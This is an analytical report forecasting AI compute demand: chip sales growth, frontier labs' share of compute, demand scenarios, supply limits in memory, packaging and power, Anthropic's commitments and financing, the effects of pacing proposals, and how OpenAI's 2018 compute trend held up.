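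Two growth rates from Epoch AI can serve as a baseline. The installed stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. These rates can't both continue for long, because a stock can't keep growing faster than the additions to it. The table projects each rate forward from the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025.

| End of year | Stock grows 3.3-fold a year | Yearly sales grow 2.5-fold |
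|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 66 million H100e | 53 million |
| 2027 | 218 million | 137 million |
| 2028 | 719 million | 345 million |

The lower path is the better baseline. The 3.3-fold rate includes the surge of 2023, when sales grew about sixfold. The lower path implies that the stock will grow 2.7-fold in 2026, close to the 2.6-fold growth Epoch AI measured over the past year. Epoch AI also sees signs that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, though the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's new Rubin chips. AI 2027's older *Compute Forecast* projected a stock of 100 million H100e by December 2027. The lower path gives about 110 million in operation by then, allowing one quarter for installation.

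Nvidia's latest results fit the lower path, which implies total sales of about 9 million H100e in the third quarter. It reported $107.6 billion of data centre revenue for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. In recent years, 80% to 85% of that revenue has come from computing products and the rest from networking. If that split still holds, and if the average chip was a GB300 at about $43,000, Nvidia sold around 2.1 million chips, or 5.2 million H100e. Nvidia's chips provide a little over 60% of the world's AI compute, so sales by all suppliers would have been somewhat under 8.7 million H100e.

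Growth may be slowing, however. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the current quarter, up 12% from $115.8 billion. But secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that the current quarter has an extra week. Revenue per week would rise only about 4%, whereas total revenue grew by 20% in the previous quarter. Companies often set targets they expect to beat, so this is weak evidence of a slowdown.

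The same filing separates Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers, the largest owners of cloud data centres, from its other data centre sales.

| Data centre buyers | Year earlier | Latest quarter | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | $35.1 billion | $60.1 billion | 71% |
| AI clouds, industry and other companies | $16.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 195% |

The second group accounted for more than half of the growth. Frontier labs may still have been behind half or more of it, because AI clouds such as CoreWeave rent chips to labs. Those chips are categorized here by the cloud that bought them, although the demand identity counts them toward the lab that uses them.

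Sales to hyperscalers grew at almost exactly the same rate as their capital expenditure, or capex. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* found that the combined capex of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had grown 70% a year. At that rate, they would spend $770 billion in 2026. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) reported that these companies, except Oracle, planned to spend a total of about $650 billion in 2026, up 81% from $359 billion in 2025.

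With chips 30% more cost-effective each year, 70% more spending buys about 2.2 times as much compute. That is less than the 2.5-fold growth in sales, and faster growth among other buyers could explain the difference.

Forecasts based on Nvidia alone would miss a growing part of the market. SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (2026) reports that Broadcom's total sales rose 86% in the quarter to early August, and Channel Insider's *Broadcom AI Chip Revenue Jumps 221% as Custom Silicon Challenges Nvidia* reports a much larger rise in its AI chip revenue. Labs are now among Broadcom's direct customers. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, the company delivered TPUs in high volume to Anthropic as well as Google, and shipped OpenAI's first custom chip, Jalapeno.

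Installations are worth watching as well as sales, because customers may not be able to deploy all the chips that suppliers can ship. "We can ship significantly more," Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts, but the company sometimes wonders whether customers will be able to deploy the chips, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

Dollar forecasts have gone out of date quickly. In January, TechInsights' *Datacenter AI Accelerators Q3 2025* (2026) forecast that the market for AI processors and accelerators would grow from $220 billion in 2025 to more than $500 billion by 2028. Nvidia's computing products alone now bring in roughly $350 billion a year.

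### The small direct effect of final training runs

The five frontier labs held about 6.1 million of the 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025, or 38%. Suppose they used half of that for R&D, and a tenth of their R&D compute for final training runs. Then final runs used

0.38 × 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.02

or about 2% of the world's AI compute, equivalent to some 300,000 H100e.

The one-tenth figure is for one lab, OpenAI, in 2024, and depends heavily on the uncertain cost of GPT-4.5. Other plausible inputs give a somewhat higher result. If only 12 million H100e were running, the share would be 2.5%. If labs used 10% of all their compute to develop the models they release, as Dylan Patel estimates, it would be nearly 4%. It would be about 5% if 60% of compute went to R&D and 23% of that went to final runs, where 23% is the highest figure among the three companies that Denain and Wu studied.

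Even a large increase in compute for final runs would therefore have little direct effect on chip sales. If the labs had used five times as much in 2026 and changed nothing else, they would have needed another 1.2 million H100e, less than 4% of the 33 million in sales that the baseline implies for that year.

### What a larger model brings with it

The indirect effects could be much larger, because a larger model may also need larger experiments, cost more to serve and attract more use.

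The table shows how these effects add up if the five labs double the compute for their final runs. It starts from their fleets at the end of 2025 and adds one effect at a time. The new models have 1.4 times as many active parameters, on the assumption that the best model size grows with the square root of training compute.

| Effects included | Added compute |
|---|---|
| Final runs double | 0.3 million H100e |
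| All other R&D doubles too | 3.1 million |
| Serving the larger models takes 1.4 times as much compute | 4.3 million |
| People use the better models 20% more | 5.2 million |

With every effect included, the total is 17 times the direct effect. Most of that total comes from assuming that other R&D grows in proportion to final runs, but the two are only loosely linked, because how much a lab experiments also depends on its researchers and AI agents. Serving costs needn't rise either if the lab sells access only to a smaller model trained from the larger one.

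Better post-training and longer reasoning can have the same effects without a larger model. A forecaster who attributed all 5.2 million H100e to model size would expect demand to fall whenever models shrank. But OpenAI's fleet more than quadrupled in 2025, even though it probably released a smaller flagship model that year.

### When labs run out of room to grow

For now, labs can grow faster than chip production by taking a larger share of the world's compute. Epoch AI illustrates this with two labs, roughly OpenAI and Anthropic, that start with 20% of the total. Their compute grows fourfold a year and the world's grows threefold, so after t years their share is

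0.20 × (4/3)^t

The share doubles in 2.4 years and reaches 84% after five, which Epoch AI rounds to 80%.

The limit starts to affect other users before the share gets that high. If the labs have a share s and quadruple their compute while everyone else's stays the same, the world's total must grow by a factor of

4s + (1 − s)

Suppose the labs' compute quadruples each year while the world's total triples. When the labs hold 20% of the total, it needs to grow only 1.6-fold to supply them without taking chips from other users, so threefold growth leaves plenty of new chips for everyone else. When they hold two thirds, the total has to triple to supply them, and they take every new chip. Beyond that share, other users would have to give up chips they already have. At these rates, the two labs would go from 20% to two thirds in a little over four years. All five frontier labs together, starting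 at 38%, would reach two thirds in about two years.

The labs would reach the limit sooner if chip production grew more slowly. If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the two labs would take every new chip once they held half of that compute, which would happen in just under two years.

Until then, a forecaster can't convert growth at the labs directly into chip sales, because some of that growth would displace other users. After that, the labs' growth depends on faster chip production. For the world's stock of computing power to keep growing fourfold a year, the computing power sold each year would also have to grow fourfold. If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, spending would have to roughly triple annually.

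Dylan Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic will take about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and 40% to 50% of what is added in 2027. He expects them to control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028. He thinks the world will add about 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028.

His estimate for 2026 is close to the baseline. At the efficiency of GB200s, 30 gigawatts would support about 36 million H100e, compared with 33 million on the lower path. But to match that path in 2028, each new megawatt would have to support about 2.5 times as many H100e as a megawatt of GB200s does. If chips improve less than that, either the world must add more power than he expects or sales growth must slow.

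His figures also make it possible to check the forecast for the labs. The two labs started 2026 with about 3.3 gigawatts, so 30% of the capacity added in 2026 and 45% of that added in 2027 would bring them to about 35 gigawatts by the end of 2027. If the world had around 17 gigawatts at the end of 2025, it would have about 97 by then, and the labs would hold 36% of it. To hold half by the end of 2028, they would need 70% of everything added that year.

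The newest chips do more computation per watt, and the labs would hold a disproportionate share of them. OpenAI's additions in 2025 were about 1.5 times as efficient as those in 2024. If each year's chips improved by that much, taking 58% of the 2028 additions would give the labs half of the world's computing power. Reaching 58% is plausible if they take 45% in 2027, though their share of new chips would still have to keep rising.

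OpenAI's plans suggest slower growth. Epoch AI reports that the company expected to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, and Anthropic has the same, the two would have 24 instead of 35. The plan predates much of this year's growth in demand, so OpenAI may have raised it since.

Dylan Patel sees price as the main obstacle to the labs taking 70% of the world's compute. At the usual $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year, almost anyone can make money by serving an open model, so he thinks the labs would have to pay $25 million to $50 million to get that share. They could afford this only if their revenue per megawatt kept rising, which depends on being allowed to release their best models. OpenAI was still holding back GPT-6 Astra when he gave the interview in August, but it released the model the following month, which removed one reason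 for doubt.

Ownership is a misleading measure of this concentration. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic already use much of that compute. If the two labs rent more, their share of compute use can rise sharply without any change in who owns the chips.

### Four scenarios

The scenarios below apply the demand identity over three years. The world's running compute starts at 100 points, divided as in the 2% calculation: 1.9 points for final runs, 17.1 for the labs' other R&D, 19 for their inference and 62 for everyone else. One point would be roughly 0.4 million H100e at the end of 2026.

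In the first scenario, labs keep making their training runs larger. Compute for final runs grows fourfold a year, the labs' other compute threefold and everyone else's twofold. Total compute at first grows 2.4-fold a year, close to the recent rate.

In the second scenario, final training runs stay the same size while inference grows fourfold a year and other R&D doubles. This resembles OpenAI's spending pattern in 2025.

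In the third case, efficiency grows faster than use. Customers give the labs' models four times as many tasks each year, but each task takes a fifth of the compute it took the year before, so inference compute falls by 20% a year. All R&D compute doubles each year. Other users' compute grows only 1.5-fold a year, because they adopt the same efficient methods.

In the fourth scenario, governments or the labs pause frontier training for all three years. Final runs stop and other R&D stays at its current level. Inference still doubles each year, but it grows more slowly than in the first scenario because the labs release no better models.

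| Scenario | Final runs, yearly | Other R&D | Inference | Elsewhere | Total after three years | Labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger runs continue | ×4 | ×3 | ×3 | ×2 | 1,592 | 69% |
| Flat runs, growing inference | ×1 | ×2 | ×4 | ×2 | 1,851 | 73% |
| Efficiency outpaces use | ×2 | ×2 | ×0.8 | ×1.5 | 371 | 44% |
| Frontier training paused | none | ×1 | ×2 | ×2 | 665 | 25% |

Total compute grows more when training runs stay the same size than when they grow, because inference starts out using ten times as much compute as final training runs. A forecast based only on the size of training runs would rank the first two scenarios in the wrong order.

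Chip sales depend on the compute added each year, so they differ even more between scenarios than total compute does. The next table converts each year's additions into spending, assuming that chips become 30% more cost-effective annually. It compares spending with the year before the scenarios begin, when the stock of compute is assumed to have tripled. It leaves out replacements, which would add only about 8 points over the three years if chips last five years.

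| Scenario | Chip spending in year 1 | Chip spending in year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger runs continue | ×1.6 | ×6.8 |
| Flat runs, growing inference | ×1.6 | ×8.4 |
| Efficiency outpaces use | ×0.5 | ×1.0 |
| Frontier training paused | ×0.9 | ×2.2 |

When efficiency outpaces use, spending halves in the first year even though the world's compute grows by 46%. Chipmakers are exposed to this drop because they sell additions to the stock of compute. If the stock has been tripling and then grows by half, its owners buy fewer new chips than before, even though they have more compute than ever.

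The pause reduces spending by about 9% in the first year, and spending then recovers. Most of the difference between the pause and the first scenario comes from slower growth in other R&D and inference. If the labs stopped only their final training runs and everything else grew as in the first scenario, total spending after three years would be 8% lower. The effect of a pause on chip sales therefore depends mainly on whether it also covers experiments and whether people keep finding new uses for existing models.

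The first two scenarios would require enormous spending. Nvidia's data centre revenue is running at about $430 billion a year, and a 6.8-fold rise would take it to nearly $3 trillion.

### Which input matters most

The next table varies one growth rate at a time and keeps the others at their values in the first scenario. The ranges are judgements about what is plausible, based mostly on the scenarios above.

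| Input | Range of yearly growth | Total after three years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs | none to ×5 | 1,471 to 1,708 | 237 |
| Other R&D | ×1 to ×3 | 1,148 to 1,592 | 444 |
| Compute used elsewhere | ×1.5 to ×2.5 | 1,306 to 2,065 | 759 |
| Labs' inference | ×0.8 to ×4 | 1,089 to 2,295 | 1,206 |

The forecast is most sensitive to growth in the labs' inference compute, followed by growth in compute used elsewhere. Inference ranks first partly because its growth rate has the widest range. Lowering one growth rate at a time by a quarter would reduce the total by 17% to 19% for inference, other R&D or compute used elsewhere, but by only 4% for final training runs.

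Forecasts based on frontier labs usually pay too little attention to compute used outside those labs. This compute starts out as 62% of the total, analysts know less about it than about the labs, and demand from its users may not follow the labs' plans. Some of those users are Chinese, though Dylan Patel estimates that China receives less than 10% of the new data centre power for AI.

In practice, the inputs would also move together. Inference brings in the revenue that pays for R&D, so a sharp fall in inference could make a lab cut its experiments and training runs too. If the efficiency scenario also stopped R&D from growing, the total after three years would be about 238 points instead of 371. But cheaper inference could raise a lab's profits, as Anthropic's results this year suggest, and the lab could spend the extra money on R&D.

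## Whether supply, money and policy allow the forecast

The forecasts so far assume that suppliers can deliver whatever labs and other users order. In practice, the smallest of three quantities decides how many new chips go into use:

new chips in use = the smallest of (chips buyers want, chips they can pay for, chips that companies can make and power)

Suppose buyers want 60 million H100e in a year and can pay for 50 million, but suppliers can deliver only 33 million, the baseline for 2026. Sales are then 33 million. If buyers decide they want only 40 million, demand has fallen by a third, but sales are still 33 million. Sales don't fall until demand drops below 33 million, and even then old orders can sustain them for some months. Queues, prepayments and rental prices change sooner.

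### Chips, memory and electricity

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks three inputs that every leading accelerator needs. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes logic wafers, the silicon discs that carry the circuits for arithmetic. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that feed data to those circuits. TSMC also does the advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The finished chips then need a building and electricity.

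| Limit | Time to add capacity | Sign that it is holding sales down |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | About a year and a half or more for a new plant | AI chip designers take wafers from phone makers |
| Packaging | Roughly a year, judging by 2025 | Finished logic and memory chips wait for assembly |
| HBM | More than a year and a half | Buyers offer to pay for the supplier's factories |
| Power | Often years for a new grid connection | Finished buildings and chips wait for electricity |
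| Construction | About two years for a gigawatt | Chips ship faster than operators install them |

Chip designers can get more of an input if total production grows or if they take a larger share of it:

growth in supply to AI chips = growth in total production × growth in AI's share

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic. If they had taken all the rest, they would have had at most 11% more packaging and HBM, but about eight times as much logic. The baseline's 2.5-fold yearly growth therefore depends on new packaging and memory plants, while the supply of logic can still grow for a few years by taking capacity from phones and PCs.

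TSMC told investors on 15 October 2026 that it saw no sign of weakening demand, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. The company estimates demand itself, allowing for its customers' finances, data centre construction and power supply, and it had sent a team to the United States to check sites and electricity. It still expected demand to exceed supply, and supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. TSMC has an interest in reassuring investors, but it is spending $60 billion to $64 billion on capex this year and would bear much of the cost of building too much.

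TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, was less certain about the size of the gap. He said customers keep raising their requests while TSMC expands, so he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). Buyers in a shortage sometimes ask for more than they need, hoping to get enough, so rising requests probably overstate demand somewhat.

New plants won't add much supply before late 2027. TSMC's second Arizona plant, which is built and now receiving its equipment, should start production in the third quarter of 2027, and an additional plant in Tainan should follow in the first half of 2028 (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid to high single-digit percentage each year. If it grows 7% a year, and the number of AI chips grows 1.6-fold a year with the same wafer area per chip, the four designers' 12% share would reach 40% by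 2028. TSMC is putting most of its new capacity into advanced processes, which would slow that rise, but newer chips tend to use more silicon, which would speed it up. Smartphones brought in only 21% of TSMC's revenue last quarter, so AI companies can take only a limited amount of capacity from phone makers.

Packaging was the first bottleneck. In late 2024 and early 2025 the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's packaging output, and by the end of 2025 expansion had reduced their share of packaging wafers to 80–85%. Packaging supply may have tightened again since, because eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) described both memory and packaging bottlenecks as growing in June. Packages are also getting larger. TSMC now makes some that cover five times the largest area a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure, and it is developing versions nine and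 14 times that area. The nine-times version takes up 1.8 times as much space as the five-times version, so a packaging line can make only slightly more than half as many.

Memory has been the tightest input since 2025. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that all three makers were effectively sold out and that the shortage would probably last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the machines in them. Few buyers would offer this if they could get the memory another way, so it is strong evidence that memory is limiting chip sales.

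The quantity of memory is a bigger constraint than its price. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. HBM accounted for about $20 billion of that increase and made up two thirds of component costs by the end of 2025. If HBM became 50% more expensive, component costs would rise by a third. But components make up at most a quarter of Nvidia's prices, because its gross margin is about 75%. Passing on the whole increase would therefore raise those prices by about 8% at most, and few labs would cancel an order over that.

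Some of the extra HBM that American chip designers bought in 2025 would previously have gone to China. Chinese companies had been major buyers, and Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks in December 2024, before new US export controls closed that market. That supply can be redirected only once, so further growth has to come from new production.

Chips seem to have been a tighter limit than electricity or construction in 2026, though the evidence is mixed. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, concluded in May that chip production had become "a binding constraint". TSMC's own checks support this. However, the heads of Microsoft and Broadcom have warned that buyers may not be able to install all their chips. If power became the main limit, uninstalled chips would pile up and chip prices would soften, while rents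 for powered sites would keep rising.

The baseline leaves little spare power. It implies sales of 84 million H100e in 2027. If new chips are 1.5 times as efficient as GB200s, they will need about 46 gigawatts, just under the 50 gigawatts that Dylan Patel expects the world to add that year. Companies already compete for sites with a grid connection. Fluidstack, which is developing data centres for Anthropic, is using five sites with different partners, including the former bitcoin miner TeraWulf. It chose this approach because a data centre can open much sooner on a site that already has power and permits than on empty land.

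### What Anthropic owes and what it earns

Anthropic's stock market listing in November makes it the best test of whether a lab can pay for its orders. On 2 November it reported $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases. Eight days later it raised the figure to $900.9 billion, most of it for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The table breaks down the total by period.

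| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | $30 billion |

Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of the earlier total carries conditions or termination rights.

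Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion comes to $68 billion a year, slightly less than it has committed to pay over the next 12 months. Revenue would have to grow by about 70% to match the average annual payment for 2028 to 2030. At the third quarter's growth rate, that would take a little over four months, so the commitments are large but not absurd.

Anthropic's cash and credit would give it some time if growth stopped. Nolan puts its cash, short-term investments and available credit at $146.6 billion at the end of September, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the listing raised a record $81.3 billion. Costs other than compute are roughly $22 billion a year, excluding one unusual charge. If revenue stayed at $68 billion, Anthropic could meet its commitments until about the middle of 2030. If revenue fell by half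 and stayed there, the money would run out in spring 2029. This test is crude because it counts pay in shares as a cash cost and assumes that Anthropic places no new orders.

Anthropic's reported losses are a poor measure of its ability to pay. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The third-quarter loss included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, as well as the expensive short-term compute, as Rijo reports. Without the non-cash charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

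The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion for the quarter and $104 billion for nine months. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of the nine-month loss to an accounting adjustment. Investors had lent Anthropic money through notes convertible into shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of the shares it owed them, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss although no cash leaves the company. The operating loss over the nine months was only $1.3 billion, and Mowshowitz calculates that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half.

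### Whether lenders will keep paying

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as an example to argue that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme. Investors have since agreed to lend nearly all of that, with about $35 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and $15.2 billion for data centres to house them.

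In the TPU loan, a company set up only for this deal borrows $34.5 billion in stages, buys the racks as they arrive and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the lenders, who can claim the racks if the payments stop. Broadcom, which sells the systems, has promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

Lenders charge 5.75% on the $24 billion of debt that Broadcom backs and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't. At the higher rate, interest on the $24 billion would cost another $660 million a year. Broadcom's backing explains only part of that difference, because the lenders it protects are also repaid first. The unprotected $4.5 billion shows that some investors will take a direct risk on Anthropic.

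It is harder to say whether the method can keep growing. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to use it for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the first deal's price, the computing systems alone would require about $690 billion of debt, and Broadcom would back $600 billion of it if its share stayed the same. Broadcom's investors might object long before then. Later loans would have to rely more on the labs' own credit, at higher interest rates.

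Kahn provides the main opposing evidence. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay only for what they use. In June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion in future contracted revenue, less than a sixth of what it owes for the next 12 months. It has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which would narrow the gap. Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. Even if its estimates are right, there is roughly a one in ten chance that demand will be weaker than it planned for.

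Epoch AI addresses whether labs can borrow now, while Kahn addresses whether they can repay later. Epoch AI's argument matters more for chip sales through 2027, and Anthropic's record share sale has strengthened it. Smaller companies may run short of money sooner. The Information described capital as the main bottleneck after a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which borrow to buy chips and rent them out.

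From 2028, money could also limit the frontier labs. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that OpenAI expects to spend about $750 billion on compute through 2030. Together with Anthropic's commitments, that comes to $1.2 trillion, or around $250 billion a year. In the baseline, chip spending grows about 1.9-fold a year, which would take Nvidia's data centre revenue alone from $430 billion to about $1.6 trillion in two years. Labs rent most of their chips, which spreads the cost over several years, but their currently planned spending would still cover only a modest part of that revenue. Planned spending has been rising quickly, however. OpenAI's forecast was $665 billion earlier this year, and about nine months before Parekh's September article, Anthropic told investors it would spend $180 billion on servers through 2029.

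### Suppliers that finance their customers

Broadcom's guarantee helps pay for systems that Broadcom sells, and Amazon has gone further by investing in its customer. inter.capital, an investment site, reports that in April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, most of it tied to milestones. In return, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Amazon's investment could therefore fund up to a quarter of that spending. Cape Fear Advisors also found a credit facility in Amazon's accounts that lets Anthropic borrow more as Amazon delivers more compute.

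An order that the supplier helps finance is weaker evidence of demand than one Anthropic can pay for with customer revenue. Even if it uses all the chips, Anthropic might have ordered fewer without the supplier's help. This is a small concern for the chips it uses today, because its third-quarter revenue was well above the nearly $10 billion it spent on compute. Supplier financing could be inflating orders for 2028 and later by more, since those depend on revenue that doesn't exist yet.

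Double counting inflates apparent demand too. One set of TPU racks can appear in Anthropic's commitments, in the leasing company's debt and in Broadcom's orders, so a forecaster who adds up announcements from labs, lenders and chip companies may count the same gigawatt three times. Counting each chip once, either when it ships or when it starts running, is safer.

Long contracts and guarantees also delay the effect of a fall in demand. A lab whose customers leave still has to take and pay for the capacity it ordered, so chip sales can hold up while utilisation falls. The eventual drop in sales may then be sharper. If Anthropic stopped paying for its TPUs, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and used chips would compete with new ones when buyers were already scarce.

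### The fall in AI shares

Investors grew much more worried in autumn 2026. On the day of TSMC's confident forecast, shares in Samsung, SK Hynix and other Asian technology companies dropped sharply. 박 attributes this to doubts about returns and financing, rising interest rates and calls to slow AI development. On 5 November, the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology companies, fell 5.5%, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) also cites fear that the Democrats' midterm election victory would slow data centre construction. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026).

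None of these fears was about idle chips. Higher interest rates alone can lower share prices substantially, even when every chip is busy. If investors want a return of 8% a year, a profit of $100 in ten years is worth $46 to them today. If they want 10%, it is worth $39, about 17% less, even though the expected profit is the same.

Orders and guidance have held up since the fall began. Anthropic's commitments rose by $5.5 billion between its filings of 2 and 10 November, which came before and after the worst day of the fall. Its shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day of trading, even though US indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Nvidia still forecast higher revenue for the current quarter, although revenue per week would grow slowly. In October TSMC kept its capex plan and raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth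 from just over 40% to about 44%.

These figures are not yet strong evidence either way, because companies order chips many months ahead. TSMC hasn't given a budget for 2027, but the average analyst forecast in October was about $75 billion. A much lower budget would be better evidence of weakening demand than any share price. A long slump in share prices could itself cause the fall in orders that investors fear, by making it more expensive for labs and their suppliers to raise money.

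### What the pacing proposals would restrict

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed several legislative measures for frontier labs. The table shows how each proposal relates to the uses of compute described earlier.

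| Proposal | Compute it would restrict | Compute it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tools to pace automated AI development (open letter) | None until governments use them, then research by AI agents and the experiments they run | Inference for customers, use outside the labs |
| Risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside labs (Amodei) | None directly, though a bad result could delay a release | Nearly everything |
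| Government power to block risky training (Amodei) | Some final runs and large reinforcement learning runs | Most experiments, inference, use outside the labs |
| A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next (Amodei) | The new model's work on research | Research with older models, inference for customers |

Blocking a training run would have little direct effect on chip sales, since final runs use only about 2% of the world's AI compute. Labs would also find other work for the chips, as OpenAI did when it restricted research on Astra in August.

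The waiting period could matter more if AI agents drive most of the growth in experiments. As an upper limit, suppose a lab builds one much stronger model a year and a 75-day wait pauses all growth in demand for compute. Growth that now takes 365 days would then take 440, lowering the growth rate from 2.5-fold to 2.1-fold a year. The real effect should be much smaller, because customers could use the new model during the wait and older models could continue doing research.

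Amodei opposes a general pause, so his plan is much milder than the scenario with paused training, in which chip spending still doubled over three years. California nonprofits want to go further and, according to EconoTimes, are asking a court to stop five groups of developers from building or deploying more capable systems. Such an order would limit training and the growth in inference that better models bring, but labs could still serve their existing models.

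Labs are unlikely to slow down much without legislation. According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company will accept evaluators inside it even if other labs do not, but wants the other measures to apply to the whole industry. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Amodei's first call for a slowdown in September. But Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture".

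Export controls have had a clearer effect on the chip market so far, although in a shortage they mostly change who gets the chips. The memory that Chinese companies could no longer buy in 2025 went into American accelerators. If supply catches up with demand, the controls would start to reduce total sales, because other buyers would no longer be waiting to take China's share.

Limits on data centre construction would affect chip sales more than any of the pacing proposals would, because all compute needs a building and electricity. If new rules cut the power added each year by a fifth, and chips were plentiful, up to a fifth of new chips would have nowhere to run. Decisions on permits and grid connections therefore matter at least as much to a forecast as decisions on frontier training.

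## How earlier forecasts of compute fared

Analysts have extrapolated trends in AI compute since at least 2018, and several of their forecasts are now old enough to check. The errors in those forecasts give some idea of how much to trust a new one.

### How to score a forecast

A forecaster has to specify in advance the quantity, the date and the source that will settle the question. "The world's AI compute will triple" is too vague, because it could refer to chips sold or to chips running. At the end of 2025 those totals differed by 4 to 8 million H100e, enough to change whether a forecast was judged correct.

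When a forecast of a training run's compute is wrong, the error can come from the speed of the lab's fleet, the share of it used for the run, the run's duration or the utilisation. Dividing the actual value of each factor by its forecast value shows how much it contributed to the error. A smaller fleet than expected points to a shortage of chips, power or money, while a smaller share or a shorter run mostly reflects the lab's choices. For a forecast in dollars, the same method separates errors in the amount of compute from errors in its price.

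### OpenAI's trend of 2018

OpenAI's 2018 post *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", estimated the compute used to train well-known AI systems. Compute for the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from October 2017. It doubled every 3.4 months, or about 11.5-fold growth a year.

The post measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. OpenAI counted the operations where a paper gave enough detail, and otherwise estimated them from the hardware and training time. For AlexNet the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, so measurement error was small compared with the growth.

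OpenAI thought the trend might last several more years if the economic incentive was strong enough, and warned against being confident that it would stop soon. It named no future figure or date, so the test here is whether the trend line held.

Training AlphaGo Zero took about 1,700 petaflop/s-days of compute, 300,000 times as much as AlexNet. If that trend had continued until GPT-3's release 31 months later, training compute would have grown nearly 600 times more, to about 1 million petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 took 3,640, roughly double AlphaGo Zero's total but only about 1/280 of what the trend implied.

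Much of that miss comes from starting the line at AlphaGo Zero, which was unusually large for its time. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used the same doubling time but a lower line. That line gave 20,000 petaflop/s-days at GPT-3's release, 5.5 times what GPT-3 used. The two lines differ 50-fold in height, but on a trend this steep that is only 19 months.

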